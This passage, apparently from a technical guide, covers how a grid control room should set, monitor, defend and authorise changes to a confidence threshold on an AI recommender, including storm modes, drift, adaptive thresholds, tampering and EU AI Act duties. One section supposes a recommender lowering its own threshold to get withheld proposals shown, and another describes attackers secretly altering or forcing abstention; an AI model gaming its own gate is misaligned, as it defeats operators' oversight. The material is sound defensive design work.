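The better argument for large steps is that small ones would make little difference to operators. Moving from 0.85 to 0.90 hides about seven recommendations a week, so a step of 0.01 would hide one or two. The replay also couldn't show whether such a step was worthwhile, because the whole band from 0.85 to 0.90 contains only seven unsafe recommendations. Having three settings also fits Kraft and colleagues' suggestion to give users two or three vetted presets.

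The control should offer only settings that the engineers tested. In the worst case, a threshold between 0.80 and 0.85 could let through all 26 of the unsafe recommendations seen at 0.80 but only slightly more recommendations in total than the 1,100 shown at 0.85. Nearly 2.4 percent of the recommendations shown would then be unsafe, a higher share than at either tested setting. The untested threshold would also have no separate bound on its unsafe share. If an operator asks for 0.83, the software can offer 0.80 or 0.85.

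## What can make an approved range unsafe?

The organisation approved thresholds from 0.80 to 0.90 based on a replay. It assumed that future situations would resemble the replayed ones, that the recommender would remain the one engineers tested, and that the software would apply the threshold shown on the screen. A storm, an update or an intruder can make one of these assumptions false without changing how the operator's slider looks.

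### The range in a storm

In the replay, 10 percent of all recommendations were unsafe. Suppose that this rises to 30 percent in a severe storm, because lines disconnect without warning and the wind forecast is poor. Suppose also that the score works as well as before, so each threshold lets through the same fractions of sound and unsafe recommendations as in the replay. A threshold of 0.80 lets through 70.8 percent of sound recommendations (1,274 of 1,800 in the replay) and 13 percent of unsafe ones (26 of 200).

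In 2,000 storm situations, there would be 1,400 sound recommendations and 600 unsafe ones. Applying the same fractions gives:

| Threshold | Sound shown | Unsafe shown | Unsafe share | Coverage | Limit broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 1,195 | 192 | 13.8% | 69% | Unsafe share |
| 0.80 | 991 | 78 | 7.3% | 53% | Unsafe share |
| 0.85 | 843 | 48 | 5.4% | 45% | Unsafe share |
| 0.90 | 693 | 27 | 3.75% | 36% | Coverage |
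| 0.95 | 387 | 6 | 1.5% | 20% | Coverage |

No setting meets both the 4 percent limit on the unsafe share and the 40 percent coverage minimum, so the permitted range for the storm is empty. A setting between 0.85 and 0.90 would probably not help. If unsafe recommendations are spread evenly through that band, a threshold with exactly 40 percent coverage would have an unsafe share of about 4.6 percent.

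The general relationship is easiest to see in odds. If *r* is the unsafe share among all recommendations, and *u(t)* and *s(t)* are the fractions of unsafe and sound ones that pass threshold *t*, then

$$\frac{\text{unsafe shown}}{\text{sound shown}} = \frac{r}{1-r}\times\frac{u(t)}{s(t)}$$

The storm raises *r*/(1 − *r*) from 1/9 to 3/7, so the odds become 3.9 times higher at every threshold. By the same formula, ignoring sampling error, the 0.80 setting exceeds the 4 percent limit once *r* passes 18 percent, and the 0.85 setting does so at 24 percent. The 0.90 setting falls below the minimum coverage at 21 percent. The range is therefore empty once *r* passes 24 percent, well below the 30 percent reached in this storm.

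The operator's screen looks much the same. The coupler recommendation still scores 0.84, but the share of sound recommendations in its score band has dropped from 95 to 83 percent.

It is also optimistic to assume that pass rates stay the same, because a storm may produce errors that the score was not trained to detect. If unsafe recommendations passed the 0.90 threshold at twice the usual rate, 7.2 percent of the recommendations that passed would be unsafe, instead of 3.75 percent.

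An annual average would not show this. If storms account for a tenth of situations, the unsafe share at a threshold of 0.80 is 2.4 percent over the whole year, well within the limit.

### When no setting qualifies

The organisation can withdraw the recommender until the storm ends, relax one of its limits, or collect enough storm data to approve something better.

Withdrawing recommendations may be better than showing them, even though it removes help when operators are busiest. With a *C* of 25, keeping the default threshold of 0.85 leads to a loss of 1,757 units over the 2,000 storm situations, compared with 1,400 for showing nothing. A threshold of 0.90 is only slightly better than showing nothing, with a loss of 1,382. Only 0.95, at 1,163, is clearly better.

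Lowering the minimum coverage appears safer than raising the maximum unsafe share. Raising the maximum unsafe share to 6 percent would readmit the 0.85 threshold, which does more harm than good in the storm. Lowering the minimum coverage to 15 percent would admit 0.95, which has an unsafe share of 1.5 percent. A recommender that gives recommendations in only one situation in five may be acceptable for a few days, provided that operators know to expect so few.

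Managers should make this decision in calm weather and write down their reasons. If they do nothing, the normal range stays in force, and they in effect accept an unsafe share of 7.3 percent without anyone agreeing to it.

The 1.5 percent is only a projection, based on the two unsafe recommendations that scored above 0.95 in the replay. The engineers would need about 300 storm recommendations that score at least 0.95 to have about an 80 percent chance of confirming that the unsafe share is under 4 percent. At 20 percent coverage, that takes about 1,500 storm situations, or 50 stormy days if each brings 30 separate situations. Replaying old storms can supply some of these, but the older the storm, the less the network resembled today's. Until the engineers have the data, withdrawal is the safer choice.

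### Operating modes

With operating modes, a control room makes this decision in advance. Each mode has its own replay, limits and permitted range. For some modes, the range will be empty from the start. After a blackout, for example, the network is split into disconnected sections and there may be few past cases to replay, so the recommender should stay off until operators have reconnected the network.

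A mode needs a measurable trigger, such as a forecast wind speed or the number of lines out of service. Otherwise the storm range applies only after a busy operator has noticed that it should. The trigger for leaving the mode should be lower than the one for entering it, so that the range does not switch back and forth in gusty weather. (Who may override the trigger is a matter for the next section.)

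The mode should also depend on when an action takes effect. If the operator is planning at 2 p.m. for an overload at 6 p.m., and a storm arrives at 5 p.m., the storm range should apply to recommendations for that overload even though the sky is still clear.

Adding modes leaves less evidence for each one, just as setting separate thresholds for different actions leaves less evidence for each action. The error allowances also add up, so with a 5 percent allowance in each of three modes, the chance of wrongly approving at least one setting can reach 15 percent.

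### Noticing gradual change

An approved range can also become unsafe gradually, without a clear trigger. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), voluntary guidance that the US cybersecurity agency wrote with other US agencies and partners in six countries, warns of *model drift*. An AI model can become less accurate when it receives data unlike its training data, or when the process it serves has changed. On the grid, new solar parks or a closed power station could cause this drift over several months.

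Too few unsafe recommendations are displayed for a count of them to show clearly that conditions have worsened. At a threshold of 0.85, the expected number would rise from 0.6 a week in normal conditions to 1.7 if conditions became as bad as in the storm. Simulating every recommendation, including the withheld ones, gives a much clearer signal, because the expected number would rise from 7 a week to 21. Even so, outcomes come too slowly to reveal a storm that lasts a day. A day of the storm would typically produce three unsafe recommendations out of ten, but about one ordinary day in 14 has three or more.

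Engineers therefore also need to watch the inputs, such as missing measurements, forecast errors and the number of lines out of service. Ortiz gives the same advice after testing a confidence threshold on Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. The model answered 300 multiple-choice questions about short videos, seeing up to 18 frames of each video in one run and six in the other.

With six frames and no threshold, the error rate rose from 23.6 to 27.4 percent. With a threshold of 0.71, the error rate among the answers it gave stayed almost the same (9.4 and 9.3 percent), but coverage fell by the ten points mentioned earlier. In a control room, this drop in coverage would be less dangerous than a rise in errors, but it could still break a coverage limit without anyone changing the threshold.

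Ortiz concludes that the model's confidence does not reflect how much evidence it has, because median confidence was 0.9 in both runs, although one used two-thirds fewer frames. This is weak support because videos are often repetitive, as Ortiz acknowledges, so the cut may have removed little evidence. Accuracy without the threshold fell by only about four percentage points, and average confidence fell by about three. A separate run supports the conclusion better. When the model saw only six frames, all from the first half of each video, accuracy fell from 82.4 to 77.3 percent, but the average probability it gave its chosen answer fell only from 0.871 to 0.861.

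The overall error rate stayed steady, but results also differed by type of question. On questions about who or what was in the scene, the software answered 81 out of 100 in both runs, but its errors rose from 6 to 11. On questions about causes, it answered fewer and got a larger share right. These numbers are small and come from one model, but they are a reason to monitor coupler moves and redispatch separately.

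### Updates to the recommender

An update can invalidate the approved range even if it improves the recommender. Suppose a new version proposes the same actions but adds 0.05 to every score. A threshold of 0.80 would then let through the same recommendations as 0.75 would have before the update, a setting that nobody tested.

An approved range can become unsafe if the recommender, the scoring method or the network model changes, because the approval covers only the version engineers tested. The software can store digital fingerprints of all three with the range and block its use if any of them has changed. CISA recommends testing AI models in simulation before each deployment, and moving them from test equipment to the live system only after sufficient testing.

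Engineers can reuse the old replay only if the supplier has not trained the new version on it, and each further version they test on it adds another chance that one passes by luck. Alternatively, the new version can score live situations in the background while operators keep using the old one. At ten situations a day, collecting another 2,000 takes 200 days, so a supplier that updates its model every month would never have an approved version in service.

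### Thresholds that adjust themselves

Some methods try to avoid repeated approvals by adjusting to errors as they occur. The best known is *adaptive conformal inference*, from *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Gibbs and Candès, 2021). It applies to software that returns a list of possible answers, and it makes the next list longer after a list that missed the right answer. *When World Models Lie* (2026) gives the rule as

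$$\alpha_{t+1}=\alpha_t+\lambda(\alpha-\mathrm{err}_t)$$

Here α is the target error rate, and α*ₜ* is the working error rate that sets the length of the current list. A lower α*ₜ* gives a longer list. The term err*ₜ* is 1 if the list missed the right answer and 0 otherwise, and λ is the step size.

The method's guarantee makes no assumption about where the data come from, so in principle it survives a storm. Adding up *T* updates shows why:

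$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathrm{err}_t-\alpha=\frac{\alpha_1-\alpha_{T+1}}{\lambda T}$$

The working rate cannot move far below 0 or above 1. When it reaches 0, the list contains every answer, so the next outcome must be a success and the rate rises. When it reaches 1, the list is empty, so the next outcome must be an error and the rate falls. The right-hand side therefore shrinks as *T* grows. With a 4 percent target and a step of 0.05, the average error is within about two percentage points of the target after 1,000 outcomes.

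That would take the control room 100 days, and the guarantee covers only the average over the whole period, so one week could have 10 percent errors if other weeks had almost none. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (Gibbs and Candès, 2022) gives results for shorter periods and no longer requires knowing the size of the change in advance.

A similar rule for the grid could raise the threshold by 0.048 after each unsafe recommendation displayed and lower it by 0.002 after each sound one. These changes balance when one in 25 displayed recommendations is unsafe, which is the 4 percent limit. But if the storm begins with the threshold at 0.85, the threshold rises by an average of only 0.0007 per displayed recommendation. It would need more than 70 of them, or over five stormy days, to reach 0.90. A larger step would react faster but would also make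 the threshold jump around in normal conditions.

The rule also depends on prompt feedback. If the operator opens the coupler at two o'clock to prevent an overload expected at six, the measured result is not available for four hours, and if the operator refuses the recommendation, there is no measured result. A simulation can provide a substitute, but it repeats any errors in its network model. Without feedback on withheld recommendations as well, the threshold could rise above every score and stay there, because no recommendation would be shown that could lead to lowering it.

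Such a rule is also hard to combine with a permitted range. The guarantee in *When World Models Lie* requires that nothing restrict the working error rate. Keeping the automatic threshold between 0.80 and 0.90 would break the equivalent condition, but letting it move freely would allow it to leave the range the organisation approved. A control room could instead calculate the automatic threshold without applying it, and treat any value outside the range as a warning that conditions have changed.

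The CARE method of Zhang and colleagues, which learns from human answers to uncertain cases, offers a guarantee for each point in time, not just for a long-run average. Its confidence threshold varies with the type of case and with how much several versions of the model agree. The guarantee assumes that all cases are independent and come from the same population. A storm breaks that assumption, so the guarantee does not hold during one. The method that does tolerate storms controls only the long-run average.

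CARE's guarantee also covers the combined decisions of the AI and the human, and it counts every human decision as correct. In a test on driving data with a 5 percent error target, the AI made 73 percent of the decisions and humans made the rest. Of all decisions, 4.4 percent were counted as wrong, and all of those were the AI's, so its own error rate was about 6 percent. A limit on the unsafe share of displayed recommendations, like the one on the grid, is stricter than CARE's guarantee. Human answers improve the model immediately but join the calibration data only at the next scheduled recalibration. The experiments also used approximations that the proof of the main result does not cover.

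### Deliberate interference

Someone who wants to harm the grid could try to make the recommender show more unsafe actions or withhold more sound ones. No published case involves a confidence threshold, but attacks on comparable settings are well documented. The US research organisation MITRE keeps a public catalogue of attacks on industrial control systems, ATT&CK for ICS, which has entries for altered operating parameters and alarm settings.

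MITRE's *Modify Parameter* (2020) describes an attack that changed parameters in heating controllers in Lviv, Ukraine, causing them to report incorrect measurements. Repairs took two days. In an attack on the sewage system at Maroochy, Australia, an intruder altered data so that pumping stations malfunctioned, and 800,000 litres of raw sewage spilled. According to MITRE's *Modify Alarm Settings* (2020), the same intruder disabled the alarms at four pumping stations, so no alerts reached the central computer. The entry also lists a 2026 campaign against water systems in which attackers manipulated shutdown and alarm logic.

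On the grid, the simplest way to interfere would be to change the threshold while the screen still showed the old value. If the software used 0.70 while the screen showed 0.85, operators would see 2.2 unsafe recommendations a week instead of 0.6, but would check them only as carefully as 0.85 requires.

False inputs could do damage even if nobody changed the threshold. The confidence score would rise or fall because it was based on false data about the network, and the check of hard limits would have the same error if it used the same measurements. CISA tells operators to include adversarial inputs and poisoned training data in their threat models.

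Forcing the system to abstain may be harder to notice, since its silence looks like caution. If the software used a threshold of 0.95 instead of 0.85, recommendations would fall from about 39 to 18 a week, or from five or six a day to two or three. But even at 0.85, about one ordinary day in ten has three or fewer. CISA's *Inhibit Response Function (TA0107)* similarly notes that protective functions can appear fine after someone has altered them, because they are inactive most of the time. The harm would be greatest if the system abstained during an emergency when the operator had no time to find another remedy.

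### Defences

The permitted range protects against intruders and poor choices by operators, but only if software outside the AI enforces it. A small separate program can hold the approved settings, compare each score with the threshold and reject any threshold outside the range. An intruder with access to an operator's account could then lower the threshold only from 0.85 to 0.80, which would add about one unsafe recommendation every three weeks. The upper limit matters just as much, because it limits how many useful recommendations an intruder can block by raising the threshold.

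MITRE recommends that only certain users be able to change parameters remotely, and that devices check the content of every such change, including changes from operators' own screens. CISA says large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in such systems, which is another reason to keep enforcement in ordinary software.

The range, the mode triggers and the fingerprints of the approved versions belong in a *signed configuration*. The organisation signs the file with a secret digital key, and the program that enforces the range checks the signature before using the file. If anyone alters a single digit, the check fails. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense, which works with MITRE, lists digital signatures among the ways to detect forged network messages. The file also needs a version number, or an intruder could restore an older file with a valid signature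 but an outdated range. A signature shows only who approved the file, so it doesn't protect against false measurements or a range that was wrong when the organisation signed it.

A further program should compare the threshold the operator set with the one the software is using. Altered software could report the expected threshold while using another, so the program should check which recommendations the software displays against its own copy of the scores. If the threshold is supposed to be 0.85, something is wrong when the software displays a recommendation with a score of 0.74, or withholds one with a score of 0.91 that passed the hard-limit check. In the example where the software secretly uses 0.70, a quarter of situations would produce such a contradiction, and the chance of finding at least one in a day of ten situations is 94 percent. If it secretly uses 0.95, the chance is 97 percent.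 The comparison would also catch ordinary software faults, which are probably more common than attacks.

Monitoring for suspicious changes is less reliable for the confidence threshold than for most industrial settings. MITRE's detection rules raise an alert only if a change has no traceable authorised source and either falls outside an approved maintenance window or lacks a change record. These conditions reduce false alarms, but an intruder using a stolen account during a normal shift could look legitimate. Operators may also adjust the threshold several times a day, which makes an intruder's change harder to spot.

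When any of these checks fails, the system needs a safe fallback state. CISA advises organisations to set thresholds for returning to non-AI systems and to plan how to bypass or replace the AI. If only the operator's setting is in doubt, the enforcing program can return to the approved default of 0.85. If the inputs, the recommender's version or the operating mode are in doubt, no threshold is trustworthy, and the panel should show "recommender offline" and the reason.

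An intruder who can trigger the fallback at will can also deprive operators of the recommender. The defence is for operators to be able to work without it, using the alarms, the forecast and their own simulations. CISA warns that heavy reliance on AI can erode manual skills, so operators need regular practice with the recommender switched off, including in simulated storms.

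## Who may change the threshold and its range?

The program that enforces the permitted range can reject a threshold of 0.70, but it also has to reject an approved setting if the person choosing it has no authority to do so. A control room has four separate powers to assign:

- *Choosing a setting* moves the threshold among the approved values, which are 0.80, 0.85 and 0.90 in the running example.
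- *Switching the operating mode* replaces one approved range with another, for instance when a storm arrives.
- *Changing the range* adds or removes approved values.
- *Disabling the gate* makes the software show every recommendation, whatever its score.

Every operator should be able to switch off the recommender at their own desk without asking anyone. This differs from disabling the gate because it leaves the operator with no recommendations.

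### Who should hold each power

Six parties have some claim to these powers. The operator works at a desk, and the shift supervisor runs the room. The control engineer maintains the software and runs the replays. The model owner is the employee who answers for the recommender and decides which version is in service. The safety authority is a person or committee inside the organisation, independent of operations, with the power to refuse a change. The vendor supplies the recommender. A reasonable division for the invented control room would be:

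| Role | Setting within the range | Operating mode | Permitted range | Disabling the gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Chooses for own desk | May request a switch | May request a change | May request it in an emergency |
| Shift supervisor | Chooses for shared desks | May override the automatic trigger | Comments on proposals | Emergency only, with a second qualified person |
| Control engineer | None | Maintains the trigger | Runs the replay and proposes | On a test system only |
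| Model owner | None | None | Confirms which version the replay tested | None |
| Safety authority | None | Approves the trigger | Approves or refuses | Approves the emergency procedure in advance |
| Vendor | None | None | Supplies technical information | None |
| The AI | None | None | None | None |

Operators choose the setting because they know the current conditions. A poor choice does limited harm because all three settings passed the same tests. Operators shouldn't change the range, because they can't judge error rates from their own experience.

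A measurable trigger normally switches storm mode on and off, but the supervisor can override it because the supervisor sees the whole network. The supervisor can enter storm mode early without a second opinion. Leaving it while the trigger is still active should require agreement from the on-call control engineer, who first checks whether a faulty wind sensor caused the trigger. If the storm is real, returning to the normal range would let operators use settings that nobody has approved for those conditions.

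The person who proposes a change to the range should not also approve it. An engineer who has spent months on a replay wants it to succeed, and the vendor has a commercial interest in a system that makes recommendations often. In the framework of Leyli-abadi and colleagues, a regulatory officer assesses the final decision against established standards. Checking every change to the threshold this way would take too long during a shift, so it is better for the safety authority to examine the range once, before anyone uses it.

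### Why the AI holds none of these powers

A recommender that could lower its own threshold could show operators proposals it would otherwise have to withhold. Retraining it on operators' acceptances would give it an incentive to do so. The replay would also be much less useful, because the engineers tested fixed settings, not how the recommender would choose among them.

An automatic trigger for storm mode is different because it follows a fixed rule that people approved in advance. Separate software can also propose a setting, as long as the operator makes the choice.

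But operators may accept every proposal without thinking. Douer and Meyer argue that giving a person a formal role does not ensure that the person contributes anything, and they offer a way to measure the contribution:

$$\text{Resp}(X)=\frac{H(X\mid Y)}{H(X)}$$

Here *X* is the person's choice and *Y* is the system's output. *H(X)* is the uncertainty about the choice, measured as Shannon entropy, and *H(X | Y)* is the uncertainty that remains once the output is known. The result is 1 if the choice is independent of the output and 0 if the output determines it.

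Suppose the software proposes raising the threshold half the time and keeping it the other half. If the operator overrides one in ten proposals of each kind, the operator's share is 0.47. If the operator overrides one in a hundred, the share is 0.08, and the software is in effect setting the threshold. The measure doesn't assess the quality of the operator's decisions, since an operator who rejected proposals at random would also score well. A manager could still use it to check whether the operator has the power in practice that the role table grants.

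### Precedents from alarm management

Process plants have dealt with a similar problem for decades: a badly chosen alarm limit can flood operators with messages or leave them without a warning. The main standards for managing alarms are ISA-18.2 in the United States and its international counterpart, IEC 62682. Alarm engineers distinguish between *shelving*, in which an operator silences an alarm for a limited time, and *suppression by design*, in which approved logic silences it automatically, for example while a pump is shut down. A permanent change to the alarm's limit goes through *management of change*, a formal process of review and approval.

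These practices correspond fairly well to the first three powers. Choosing a setting is like shelving because it is temporary and the operator decides it. The mode trigger is like suppression by design, and a new range needs management of change.

The standards do not specify who should approve which changes. iTeh Standards' *Management of alarm systems for the process industries*, a summary of IEC 62682, places roles, responsibilities and shelving procedures in the "alarm philosophy", a document that sets out a site's own rules. According to the scope statements from ISA and BSI (2015), neither standard includes a specific procedure for management of change, so a company that adopts either one still has to write its own. Siemens' *Setting a new standard in alarm management* (2021) lists alarm settings that change from one operator to the next as a common problem and attributes it to the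 lack of such procedures, though Siemens is a vendor in this market.

US pipeline rules are more specific. They call the person at the console a controller and the company an operator. *Control room management*, the rule for hazardous liquid pipelines in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires two checks that a confidence threshold also needs. At least once a month, the company must identify safety-related points whose alarms have been inhibited for longer than maintenance or operating work required. It must also verify safety-related alarm set-points whenever someone calibrates or changes the associated instruments, and at least once a calendar year, with no more than 15 months between checks.

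PHMSA's *Control Room Management Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (2018) explains how the federal pipeline regulator applies this rule and the matching one for gas pipelines. The answers are not legally binding. According to one answer, controllers should not be able to change alarm set-points that mark the absolute critical maximum or minimum of a process variable, but they can adjust operational alarms that warn of an approaching problem. Under this guidance, controllers in the grid example could adjust the threshold but not the check of hard limits.

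According to another answer, companies cannot postpone verifying a set-point until a later inspection, because the calibration or change is not complete until the verification succeeds. A change of range should follow the same rule. The control engineer would finish the change by sending test recommendations with known scores through the live gate and checking which ones appear.

PHMSA also allows a supervisor to direct a controller's specific actions on a safety-related task only if the supervisor is a qualified controller too. Anyone who overrules a controller is in control of the pipeline and responsible for what follows, and the company's procedures should cover cases in which the controller disagrees. A shift supervisor who sets the threshold for several desks should therefore be qualified to work at those desks. The Railroad Commission of Texas (2016), a state pipeline regulator, lists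 controllers' ability to change limits and inhibit alarms as a point of alarm management.

Conflict alerts in air traffic control also need tuning. According to SESAR Joint Undertaking, a European research partnership, tuning is especially important near airports, where aircraft fly closer together and turn, climb and descend more often. Guidelines from EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, cover the requirements for such a system, its whole life cycle and its optimisation. The life cycle section includes developing a policy and a safety case, a documented argument that the system is safe enough. This is a good model for approving a permitted range, because it treats tuning as engineering work that needs its own justification, not as a response to the latest complaint from a shift.

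All of this is established practice and not experimental evidence. None of these documents shows how many accidents the rules prevent.

### The inhibited warning at Guam

On 6 August 1997, a Korean Air Boeing 747 descended too early on a night approach to Guam and hit a hill about three miles from the airport. Of the 254 people on board, 228 died. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the probable cause was the captain's inadequate briefing and execution of the approach and the other two crew members' failure to monitor it. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2000), a letter to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), lists as a contributing factor that the FAA had intentionally inhibited a ground-based warning system at Guam and failed to manage it adequately.

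The *minimum safe altitude warning* system alerts air traffic controllers when an aircraft descends below a safe height or is about to. From 1990 it covered a circle around Guam with a radius of 55 nautical miles. According to the NTSB's *Controlled Flight Into Terrain, Korean Air Flight 801* (2000), the local control centre submitted a change to reduce nuisance warnings, and a regional FAA office approved it. The new software, in use from February 1995, blocked all warnings within 54 nautical miles, leaving them active only in a ring one nautical mile wide, or 3.6 percent of the original area.

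FAA representatives called the inhibition a temporary solution, but the agency could not give investigators the specific reasons for it. It was still in place 30 months later, when the aircraft crashed. An FAA evaluation in July 1995 had noted the inhibition, but only as an "informational" item that needed no follow-up, because the agency had no established policy for operating the system. A new software version in April 1996 contained the same inhibition. Another evaluation, in April 1997, did not mention it.

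In a simulation after the accident, the original settings produced a visual and audible warning 64 seconds before impact. The controller would have had to alert the airport tower, which would then have had to alert the crew. The NTSB concluded that 64 seconds was enough time, but this is a judgement about how the controller, tower and crew would have acted. The controller was not monitoring the flight at the time, and he did not notice a visual warning that a separate display showed about six seconds before the crash.

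The FAA adjusted the system's settings to reduce false alerts and restored it in full 17 days after the accident. So false alerts could be reduced without silencing the system almost completely, although controllers still had about 18 nuisance alarms a day.

Two offices had agreed to the inhibition, but this did not prevent the failure because nobody made sure that the temporary change ended. A monthly review like the one in the pipeline rule would have taken place about 30 times while the inhibition was in force. Responsibility for the system was also unclear beyond Guam. The 105 air traffic staff the FAA surveyed after the accident disagreed about who had the authority to adjust the warning's parameters. Unclear documentation had led staff at three facilities to set the altitudes incorrectly, at two of them hundreds of feet too low.

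Raising the confidence threshold does less damage than the Guam software did, because the grid's alarms stay on at any threshold. But the motive could easily be the same. Operators who find the recommender irritating can ask for a higher threshold, and everyone who agrees to it will feel they are being careful.

### Does a more cautious setting need less approval?

Many people would accept a rule that lets operators raise the threshold freely but requires permission to lower it. Showing an unsafe recommendation does more harm than hiding a sound one, and setting the threshold too high seems unlikely to hurt anyone.

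With a *C* of 25, the replay supports this rule only up to 0.85, the setting with the lowest total cost. At the earlier rate of €2,000 a unit, moving from 0.85 to 0.95 would cost a control room about €470,000 over 2,000 situations, or 200 days. The 0.95 setting also fails the coverage limit, so an operator who chose it would leave the permitted range, even though raising the threshold looks safe.

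The rule would also push the threshold upwards over time. At 0.85, the recommender shows about 0.56 unsafe recommendations a week. If operators notice half of these and raise the threshold each time, it would reach 0.90 within about a month on average. If lowering it requires a request to the supervisor, it will probably stay there, because nobody sees the sound recommendations that would justify the request.

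Approval should therefore depend on whether a setting has passed its tests for the current conditions. Operators can raise or lower the threshold within the range without permission, but they need the safety authority's approval to set it above or below that range. An operator who has lost confidence in the recommender can switch it off. This removes more help than raising the threshold does, but the operator knows that the help is gone. PHMSA similarly describes staff who are qualified only to return a section of pipeline to normal or shut it down.

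### Expiry and shift handover

A temporary change needs an end date that takes effect without anyone remembering it. The periods below are suggestions for the invented control room:

| Change | Lapses | What applies afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Setting other than the default | At the end of the shift or when the mode changes | The default for the current mode |
| Override of the mode trigger | After two hours | The mode that the trigger selects |
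| Emergency disabling of the gate | After 30 minutes | The last approved setting |
| Permitted range | After 12 months or at any update of the recommender | Recommender offline until a new approval |

The last row is strict, since operators would lose the recommender if a replay were overdue, but it gives managers a strong reason to run the replay on time. The organisation should set the expiry date in a quiet season and send warnings well ahead, because an expiry during a winter storm would remove the recommender when operators most need it.

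Resetting the threshold at handover keeps the incoming operator from inheriting a setting without knowing why it was chosen. But the outgoing operator may have chosen 0.90 for a good reason that still holds, such as a poor wind forecast, and an automatic reset would discard that setting. As a compromise, the panel could show both the current setting and the default, and prompt the incoming operator to pick one. If the operator doesn't choose within ten minutes, the default of 0.85 applies. Both options are approved, so the operator needs no permission to keep the current setting.

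Short breaks need a less strict rule. When a controller briefly leaves the console, PHMSA lets companies decide how much to hand over, depending on how far the controller goes, for how long, and whether the alarms are audible. During a ten-minute break, the threshold can stay the same if the relief operator knows the setting.

Even with a reset, operators can return to their preferred thresholds at the start of every shift. One may always use 0.80 and another 0.90. This difference may be justified because the best threshold can depend on the operator's skill, though it would usually be a fault with an ordinary alarm limit, since the safe pressure in a tank does not depend on who is on duty. A supervisor who sees the pattern should ask for the reason before correcting it.

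### Two-person approval and emergency override

A second approver helps only if they check the change independently. Two reviewers who each miss one bad change in ten will together miss one in a hundred if their errors are independent, but still one in ten if the second signs because the first has signed. For a change to the range, the safety authority should therefore get the raw replay counts and recalculate the bounds instead of reading the engineer's summary.

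Requiring two people to change the threshold within its range would add delay but little safety, because each setting was already tested in the replay. A recommendation could stop being useful during that delay.

Disabling the gate is more dangerous than it may appear to an operator in trouble. In normal conditions, it adds the 700 recommendations that score below 0.80, of which 174 (25 percent) are unsafe. In the severe storm described earlier, 56 percent of the added recommendations would be unsafe, and operators would be least able to check them. The hard-limit check would block some of these recommendations and must stay on during any override.

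By Chow's rule, the additional recommendations are worth showing only if *C* is below 3.0 in normal conditions (526/174) or below 0.8 in the storm. In the storm, therefore, hiding a sound recommendation would have to do more harm than showing an unsafe one. This could happen in the last minutes before a blackout, if the operator has no other remedy. Such cases are too rare to justify a button on every desk, but they are a reason to keep an emergency procedure. The supervisor and a second qualified operator would both have to confirm its use, and the software would mark every recommendation whose confidence is below the approved range.

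PHMSA's advice on working hours offers a model for approving and recording emergency overrides of the threshold range. A controller may exceed the maximum hours in an emergency if safe operation requires it. PHMSA encourages written approval in advance for deviations that the company can foresee, and a written account as soon as practical for those it cannot. If the same kind of deviation keeps happening, the company should review its policies. Similarly, three emergency overrides in a winter would suggest that the permitted range or the storm mode is wrong.

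### Desks that share a setting

Suppose one operator runs the northern half of the grid and another runs the southern half, with a single threshold for both. When the northern operator lowers it to 0.80, the southern operator also sees more unsafe recommendations, without having chosen to. Separate settings avoid this, but then a recommendation with a score of 0.84 for a coupler on the boundary could appear at one desk and stay hidden at the other. Each operator might assume the other sees the same advice.

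For equipment near the boundary between two desks, the software should apply the threshold of the desk that controls the equipment and show the result to both. If the software allows only one setting for the room, the supervisor must consult both operators and choose it. If the desks handle different work, each desk's setting needs its own evidence. A range that passed on 2,000 situations from the whole network may fail at a desk that receives mostly the difficult ones.

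PHMSA allows separate control rooms to have their own programmes, but it advises companies to consider consistency and cross-training when one room serves as a backup for another. A backup grid control room should therefore use the same permitted range and defaults as the main room. Otherwise, an empty panel could mean something different there, and operators would have to learn the difference during an emergency.

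### Human oversight and modification under EU law

The main duties in the EU AI Act of 2024 apply to *high-risk* systems, which include AI used as a safety component in the supply of electricity, gas, heating or water. It is debatable whether a grid recommender is such a component. An operator confirms every action, but the Act's definition also covers components whose failure endangers people or property, so a company would be unwise to assume that the Act does not apply.

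Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it, interpret its output correctly, disregard or override that output, and stop the system. Letting operators refuse a recommendation and switch the recommender off serves the last two requirements. Article 14 does not give anyone a right to change a confidence threshold, and an adjustable threshold alone would not satisfy it. The article requires confirmation by two people only for certain biometric identification systems. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. That competence would include knowing what each threshold setting does.

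The Act also requires a new assessment after a *substantial modification* to a high-risk system. Before such a system goes into service, its provider carries out a *conformity assessment*, a check against the Act's requirements. A later change is a substantial modification if it was not foreseen or planned in that first assessment and it either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. Article 43 confirms that, for systems that continue to learn, changes planned at the first assessment do not count if the technical documentation describes them.

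If the vendor's assessment lists the settings 0.80, 0.85 and 0.90, with test results for each, an operator who switches between them does not modify the system in the legal sense. Adding 0.70 later would be an unplanned change. It might well affect compliance with the Act's accuracy requirement, because that setting failed the test on the unsafe share.

A new range from the yearly replay is harder to classify. The company has a good argument that the change was planned if the first assessment describes the replay procedure, its limits and the outermost settings the procedure may approve. A sentence saying that the threshold "may be adjusted" would support that argument much less. The classification matters because a company that makes a substantial modification to someone else's high-risk system takes on the provider's legal duties, including the new assessment.

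These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU has postponed them. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026), the high-risk rules now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as electricity supply, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. A control room that buys a recommender before the relevant date can still have the permitted range, and the procedure for changing it, written into the vendor's first assessment.

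## What should the record of a threshold change contain?

After the crash at Guam, the FAA could not give investigators the specific reasons for inhibiting the altitude warning. A control room can avoid this by working out in advance what an investigator would ask about a threshold change and having the software store the answers at the time of the change.

### From questions to fields

Suppose a line overloads at five in the morning and the investigator wants to know whether the threshold played a part. Each question calls for particular fields in the record:

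| Question | Fields |
|---|---|
| What was the setting? | Old and new threshold, permitted range, expiry |
| Who changed it, and when? | Person, role, desk, synchronised time |
| Why? | Reason |
| Under whose authority? | Version of the approved policy, and the approver if the change needed one |
| What was the network doing? | Operating mode, network state, quality of the measurements |
| What could the operator see? | Recommendations shown and withheld just before and just after the change |
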